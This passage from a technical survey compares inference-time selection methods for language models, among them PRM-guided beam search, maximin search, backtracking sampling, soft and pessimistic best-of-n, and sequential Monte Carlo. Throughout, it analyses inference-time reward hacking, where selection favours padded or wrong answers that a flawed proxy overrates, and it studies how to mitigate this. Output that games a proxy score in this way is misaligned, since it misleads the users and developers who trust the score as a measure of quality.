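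A broader test a year later found little difference between beam search and best-of-n. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and its matching PRM on 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored at the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.8–71.9 |
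| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1 |

The gap between best-of-8 and beam search was not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more tokens. Greedy search did significantly worse than best-of-8, and generating more candidates per step did not improve it. Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix found so far, anywhere in the tree, and stops at the first complete solution.

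The generator often produced a correct answer that the PRM failed to select: at least one of eight samples was right 79.8% of the time, seven points above the accuracy of best-of-8. The PRM was also less reliable earlier in a solution. Its score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Step-by-step search has to use these early scores as well as the late ones that best-of-n can rely on.

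Joo and Klabjan (2026) also got mixed results when they compared PRM-guided beam search with best-of-n on four mathematics benchmarks, using two generators and two budgets. Beam search won five of the 16 comparisons, tied two and lost nine. At 64 samples, it won on all four benchmarks with Phi-3.5-mini but on none with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was much better at competition problems. This fits the earlier finding that step-by-step guidance helps more when the generator is weak. It is also consistent with the theory, because a weak generator makes best-of-n worse too.

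Guidance from a process reward model (PRM) can still be much better than no guidance. Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from likelihood-guided beams, but when they ran the same search with a PRM, a beam of four raised accuracy over a single sample by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points on their three models. The weakest model gained the most. They did not compare the PRM search with best-of-n or test wider beams, since even a beam of four took about a week of computing for each subject and random seed.

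*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that greedy search slightly outperformed best-of-8, but the two methods used different reward models. It also points out that a process reward model trained to judge whether a step is correct does not predict whether the solution will succeed, because a correct step may not lead to a correct answer.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

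Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, makes it harder for one overrated idea to fill the beam. It keeps the set $S$ of prefixes with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is a prefix's PRM score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1, computed from the PRM's internal representations. The method assumes that similar prefixes have similar scoring errors, and $B$ limits how large those errors can be. The second term is then the largest possible total error for the set, so the program chooses the set with the best guaranteed total value.

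Suppose the program can keep two of three prefixes. The first two score 0.90 and 0.88 and are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.10 to the first. Ordinary beam search keeps the near-copies. With $B = 0.2$, the near-copies are worth $1.78 - 0.39 = 1.39$, and the first and third prefixes are worth $1.70 - 0.30 = 1.40$. Maximin search therefore keeps the more varied pair, but with $B = 0.1$ it would keep the near-copies too.

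Checking every set is impractical for large beams, since there are about 490 trillion ways to keep 16 prefixes out of 64. The program instead replaces the square root with a series of simpler problems. For each one, it builds a set one prefix at a time, with some randomness, then swaps prefixes in and out as long as this improves the result. The extra work added only 0.27% to the running time with a budget of 16.

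The remedy can save a viable prefix only if that prefix narrowly missed the beam and differs from the prefixes that got in. Suppose a beam holds four hopeless prefixes and $B$ is 0.2. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring one has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the other three, while the best viable prefix has a similarity of at most 0.3 to those three. A different set then ranks higher under the formula whenever the viable prefix scores less than 0.09 below the lowest-scoring prefix in the beam, though that set may not include the viable prefix.

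Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improves on ordinary PRM-guided beam search by 17% to 35% on average and gives the best result in 14 of 16 settings, including four ties. Their published accuracies give smaller average improvements, from 3% to 28% depending on the generator and budget, and the largest improvements come from AIME contests with only 30 problems each. In one case, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, an 88% improvement, or about two more problems solved. On the two larger benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Still, maximin search matched or beat best-of-n in all 16 settings, which ordinary beam search did not.

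The right $B$ is hard to know without true values for each step, so the experiments used an estimate based on how much the PRM's scores varied within a solution. On 100 problems, this gave 79% accuracy, compared with 76% for ordinary beam search. Fixed values of $B$ gave between 71% and 78%, with the worst result at the smallest value. With so few problems, a difference of a few points could be chance.

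### When exact values mislead a beam

Maximin search still has to discard most prefixes permanently. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* changes both the goal and the search. Its goal is to sample from a tilted distribution, where the weight on each answer need not be an exponential of its reward. The value of a prefix is the average weight of the answers that the reference model would write from it.

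Greedy and beam search can fail even when these values are exact. Suppose the reference model generates 20 random binary digits. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always gets a reward of 1/512. The weight here is the reward.

Starting with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, the chance that the last ten digits are all 0. Starting with 1 has a value of 1/512, so greedy search starts with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512. A beam of four drops every string starting with 0 by the third digit, and any beam of up to 512 drops them by the tenth. But a program that samples each digit in proportion to its probability times the resulting value starts with 0 a third of the time. When it does, sampling the remaining digits this way with exact values always leads to a reward of 1.

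The search fails because it uses average values to look for the best outcome. Greedy search would be optimal if each prefix's score were the best reward still reachable from it. In a second example, where the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$ as in KL-penalised training, beam search gets a reward of 0.50 and sampling gets about 0.67. Beam search does better in other cases.

### Sampling with backtracking

Sampling one step at a time works perfectly when the scores are exact, but small errors can build up. Suppose a model writes the letters a, b and c at random and the target forbids c, so a and b should appear equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, the sampler writes a 52.4% of the time. In a text of 100 letters, that is about two extra a's, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is about five. In 10,000 letters, it is 238 extra, almost five standard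 deviations too many.

The proposed sampler, called VGB, can undo its choices. At each move, it does the following:

1. It gives the option of removing the last step a weight equal to the current prefix's estimated value.
2. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to its reference probability times the estimated value of the longer prefix.
3. It picks one of these options at random, in proportion to the weights.

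Suppose the current prefix has an estimated value of 0.4 but its continuations average only 0.1. The sampler then goes back 80% of the time. If the continuations average 0.4, it goes back half the time. (The version in the proof also stays where it is on half its steps.) The sampler can therefore undo an earlier choice when later values turn out to be low, which is impossible in a search that only moves forward.

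The possible prefixes form a tree, with a link between each prefix and the one before it. Each link's weight is the longer prefix's reference probability times its estimated value. At each point, the sampler chooses among the links in proportion to their weights, so in the long run it visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, whose weight is the answer's reference probability times its final score. If the final scores are exact, the finished answers follow the target distribution, and errors in earlier scores affect only how long the sampler takes.

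The main guarantee holds when every estimated value is within a fixed factor of the true one. The number of moves then grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square after a small change to the method. This is much better than the exponential growth that best-of-n can face, but it still takes a lot of computation for long answers. If the estimates are accurate only on average and the final scores are not exact, the method guarantees only that typical answers from the target keep a reasonable chance of appearing, and the overall distribution may differ from the target.

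VGB is meant to sample from a whole distribution, so its tests measured variety as well as accuracy. In one test, a small language model completed strings of matching brackets. No setting tried for step-by-step best-of-n or sampling, with up to 32 candidates per step, beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

In another test, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's spread of lengths better than forward-only sampling, with an error of 70 compared with 92, a difference of about two standard errors. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. These tasks are much simpler than the mathematics problems used to test PRM-guided search, and none of the experiments involved mathematical reasoning.

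## Which gentler methods keep quality and variety, and at what price?

The backtracking sampler targets a fixed distribution instead of the highest score, so running it longer doesn't increase the optimisation pressure. Simpler methods also target a fixed distribution, but they work on finished answers or on a group of partial ones. The smallest change is to keep best-of-n and choose $n$ well.

### Stopping at the right number of draws

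*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall throughout, or fall then rise.

They state a theorem that the curve never turns more than once, but it needs a condition they leave out, that average quality changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. Suppose quality is 0 for the bottom 50% of answers by proxy score, 1 for the next 49%, 0 for the next 0.99% and 1 for the top 0.01%. Average quality is then 0.92 with 8 draws, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000.

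When there is a single peak, their algorithm HedgeTune finds it in three steps:

1. Collect a proxy score and a true score for each answer in a sample.
2. Replace each proxy score by its rank $u$, from 0 to 1.
3. Solve for the $n$ at which expected quality stops rising.

With $Q(u)$ as the average quality at rank $u$, the equation is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is positive only for ranks $u$ near the top, which for four draws means above 0.78. One more draw moves probability from the lower ranks to these top ranks. When quality is at its peak, this shift no longer raises it.

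In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the solution is 4.4, so the best whole number is 4. A rough estimate would do, because any $n$ from 2 to 10 gives a quality within 0.04 of the maximum.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea with proxies of 44 million parameters, a larger gold model and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, choosing $n$ well was enough to reach the peak. It was best not to select at all where the proxy's scores always conflicted with the gold model's.

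### Drawing the winner at random

Soft best-of-n also draws $n$ answers and scores them, but it then picks one at random. Answer $i$, with score $r_i$, wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly soft selection favours high scores. Suppose four answers to the sky prompt score 0, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.92. Best-of-4 always returns the padded answer, which scores 0.92. At a temperature of 0.17, soft selection returns the padded answer 64% of the time and the better answer, which scores 0.80, 32% of the time. A very high temperature makes all four about equally likely, which amounts to picking at random.

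*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method approaches the tilted distribution as $n$ grows. If $P_\beta$ is the tilted distribution and $P_{n,\beta}$ is what soft best-of-n produces, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\beta \,\|\, P_{n,\beta}) \leq \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right)$$

where CV is the standard deviation of $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its mean. For the full sky example at a temperature of 0.17, 100 draws bring the divergence below 0.04 nats. Lower temperatures need more draws because the target depends more on rare, high-scoring answers.

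Once $n$ is large enough, further draws therefore bring the output closer to the same target instead of pushing the proxy score harder. The method needs no more generation or scoring than best-of-n, but the user must choose two settings. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a version with only one setting. It runs best-of-n but draws the number of answers at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. If the proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the result stays within 0.007 nats of a tilted distribution with the same average score. Real scores are rarely spread that way, so in practice the guarantee applies to a distribution tilted by rank.

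Soft selection helps most when a program has drawn too many answers. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, the proxy was exact except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more draws, soft selection at the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with the same number of draws.

### A comparison with equal draws

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a simulated robot. A network proposed 75 short movement sequences, and a second simulator with deliberate errors scored them for progress and safety. The table gives the percentage of 600 episodes in which the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule.

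| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft selection, best of four settings |
|---|---|---|
| The arm responds too weakly | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| The arm responds too strongly | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5 | 45.8 |

The figure was 43.8% without selection. The softest setting lost most of the improvement, and no setting was best for every error and both measures.

The evidence for soft selection is modest. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of each difference is about three points, and Khattar and colleagues picked the best settings on the same episodes. Best-of-75 with a perfect simulator reached 49.8%, and soft selection beat it even with a faulty simulator. That could be due to chance or to a weakness in the score, which covers only the next five control steps.

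Soft selection also doesn't identify which high scores are wrong. In a separate analysis with noisy object positions, Khattar and colleagues allowed only movements that the scoring simulator predicted to be safe. Unsafe choices still rose from 95 to 161 when the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, because more candidates meant more chances for the simulator to misclassify an unsafe movement as safe.

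### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline of best-of-n through coverage, which measures how easily the reference model produces the answers of a better policy $\pi^*$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If the reference model answers correctly 2% of the time, and the better policy returns only those correct answers in the same proportions, then $C$ is 50. A lower $C$ means better coverage.

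Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples and $R$ the largest possible reward. Ignoring constant factors, and once $n$ is large enough, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

$$\frac{R\,C \ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because they are also more likely to include an answer that the proxy badly overrates. Suppose the proxy is exact except on 0.25% of answers, which it overrates by one point. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.05, but if those answers have the highest proxy scores, best-of-400 returns one of them 63% of the time.

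This is a worst case, since the same average error could be harmless if it fell on answers that are never selected. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even the ideal $n$ leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method leaves one proportional to $\varepsilon$.

Their own method reaches that limit by sampling from a different target:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

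Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight on an answer grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as in the tilted distribution. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it limits how much a rare answer can gain from a high score that may be wrong.

To sample from the target, the program draws $n$ answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through the answers in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. In the sky example with $\beta$ at 0.1, it always accepts the page of physics terms, and accepts the padded answer 87% of the time, the scattering sentence 67% of the time and the vague answer 8% of the time. It never accepts "It reflects the sea". It needs six draws on average.

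The table compares selection methods on the sky example, with each method set to give an average proxy score of 0.78. The soft and pessimistic rows show the exact target distributions, which those two methods approach with many draws.

| Method | Sea | Vague | Scattering | Padded | Physics terms | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.31 |
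| Best-of-8 | 0.4% | 16.4% | 55.4% | 23.9% | 3.9% | 0.68 |
| Soft, temperature 0.17 | 1.6% | 13.2% | 55.2% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 0.67 |
| Pessimistic, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0% | 14.9% | 63.9% | 18.2% | 3.0% | 0.73 |

Soft selection is no better than best-of-8 here, but its quality stays at 0.67 however many answers the program draws, while best-of-n returns the physics terms almost every time as n grows. The pessimistic method does better at the same proxy score because it multiplies the probability of the physics terms by only 6, compared with 11 for soft selection. Its answers are slightly less varied (0.98 nats of entropy, compared with 1.11 for best-of-8 and 1.17 for soft selection), partly because it drops a wrong answer entirely. The example suits the pessimistic method because the answers the proxy misjudges most are also the rarest and highest-scoring.

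Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic method with best-of-n on real tasks, using 8,192 answers per question from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over no selection, with the pessimistic method first and best-of-n second.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
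| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

The only difference clearly outside the margins of error is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each case but fixed $n$ at 8,192, when a smaller $n$ might have done as well. They suggest that right-or-wrong tasks hide the method's theoretical advantage, which depends on some good answers being much harder to reach than others.

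### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. They correct each score instead of changing the selection rule.

One method trains a small network on the generator's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and returns the answer with the highest result. This adds about as much computation as running the reward model.

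The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first at the best $n$ and then at 512 draws. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

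On GSM8K, the corrected reward beat the plain reward's best result at any $n$, so stopping early could not have matched it. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward altogether worked best. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line scored higher under the reward model, while a short, correct answer in the right format scored higher under the corrected reward.

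The penalty applies to unusual good ideas as well as unusual tricks, so it may reduce variety. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy but not variety.

### When all the survivors share an ancestor

Sequential Monte Carlo makes its random choices during generation, so it can drop poor candidates before they are finished. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, use it to sample from the tilted distribution. At each step $t$, their program gives a particle a weight $G_t$, and the weights along a particle's history must satisfy

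$$\prod_t G_t = e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$$

where $x_0$ is the finished output. One way to do this is to base each weight on the change in predicted reward. The first weight has no earlier prediction to compare with, so it uses the starting prediction itself. If the prediction starts at 0.2, moves to 0.5 and 0.4, and ends at 0.8, the four terms are 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. They add up to 0.8, so the weights multiply to $e^{0.8/\beta}$. The temperature sets the pressure.

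With three particles and ImageReward as the score, a Stable Diffusion model with 0.8 billion parameters beat a retrained model with 2.6 billion on GenEval and used less computation. GenEval is separate from the reward and tests whether images contain the requested objects. In another test, eight particles raised the share of toxic text in a diffusion language model's output from 0.3% to 64.7%, more than best-of-n achieved. Developers may want such text for testing safeguards.

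Resampling can remove variety even when the scores carry no information. Suppose four particles always have equal weights, and the program fills each slot with an independent random draw. After one round, an average of 2.7 of the four originals have descendants. It takes 5.8 rounds on average until all four particles descend from the same original, and there is an 82% chance that this has happened after eight rounds. Unequal weights make it happen sooner.

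The survivors then share everything their ancestor had generated. In Chen and colleagues' entropy-guided experiment, one setting resampled four particles every 8 steps in a 256-step run. By the same calculation, the finished texts would typically share about four-fifths of their content. This matters little if the program returns one text per run, but a user who wants four different texts would need four separate runs, which take four times the computation. Greedy selection reduces variety even more. Singhal and colleagues describe an earlier method that keeps only the best state at every step and copies it into all the slots.

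Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, point out that sequential Monte Carlo is exact only with infinitely many particles, and that resampling can reduce variety in practice. In a simple two-dimensional test, they also found that a diffusion model's prediction of the finished sample was close to random at the noisiest steps. Resampling based on scores of such predictions discards particles without improving quality.

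Their alternative stores past attempts in a tree. Each new attempt starts at the root and chooses branches at random, favouring those with higher estimated values. It then adds a new branch, finishes the sample, scores it, and uses the score to update the estimates along its path. A branch that looked poor can therefore be chosen again, unlike a particle removed by resampling. In the limit of infinitely many attempts, the samples follow the tilted distribution. In text-to-image generation and text completion, a version that searches for the highest reward matched best-of-n's proxy score with up to five times less computation. This doesn't show that the outputs were better or more varied.

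### Random walks and late information

The backtracking sampler VGB is a Markov chain, meaning a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current state. Its states are partial answers, and its target is the tilted distribution.

Rejection sampling on whole answers has the same target but can take far longer. In the earlier example, where a model writes a, b and c at random and the target forbids c, a 20-letter text avoids c about once in 3,300 attempts, and a 100-letter text about once in $4 \times 10^{17}$. A sampler with exact values for each partial text needs only 1.5 tries per letter on average.

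Backtracking helps when value estimates reflect each choice one step late. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which a model writes random binary digits and 73% of them should be 1. The estimated value of each partial string ignores its last digit. A sampler that only moves forward can't use these values to choose the next digit, so it writes 1s and 0s equally often. The backtracking sampler VGB can still go back one move later, when the values reflect the digit. At a typical point in the string, it goes back 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% after a 1.

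### The price of holding back

Gentler methods give up some quality when the score is accurate. If the score in the sky example matched true quality, best-of-16 would reach a quality of 0.88, and more draws would bring it close to 0.90. Soft selection at a temperature of 0.17 would stay at 0.82 however many answers it drew, and the pessimistic method with $\beta$ at 0.1 would stay at 0.81. In return, both would give the second-best answer more often.

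The loss can be larger when only correctness matters. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyse questions with two possible answers. If the model's log-odds for the right answer vary between questions with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, choosing the more probable answer is right 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for sampling.

How gently to optimise depends on how wrong the proxy is, and developers can't learn that from the proxy's own scores. HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers. The best $\beta$ for the pessimistic method depends on coverage and the proxy's error, which are both usually unknown. Developers therefore need an independent measure of quality, which they have to pay for on top of generating the answers.

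Wang and colleagues use such a sample to fit the selection rule itself. They give each candidate a weight of

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,a-1}\, e^{\,b\,r(y)}$$

and adjust $a$ and $b$ to maximise the average true score on a small set of prompts. If higher proxy scores go with worse answers, $b$ can become negative. The same method can combine several scorers, but this helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In a version of the two-answer example where one scorer is right 69% of the time, ten scorers with independent errors would be right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, ten would be right only 75% of the time, and no number of scorers would exceed 76%.

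A fitted rule may also fail on new tasks. Khattar and colleagues fitted the balance between safety and progress on three robot tasks and tested that balance on the other 57. When the scoring simulator made the arm respond too strongly, safe completion rose slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it made the arm respond too weakly, the robot finished fewer tasks safely and broke more safety rules.
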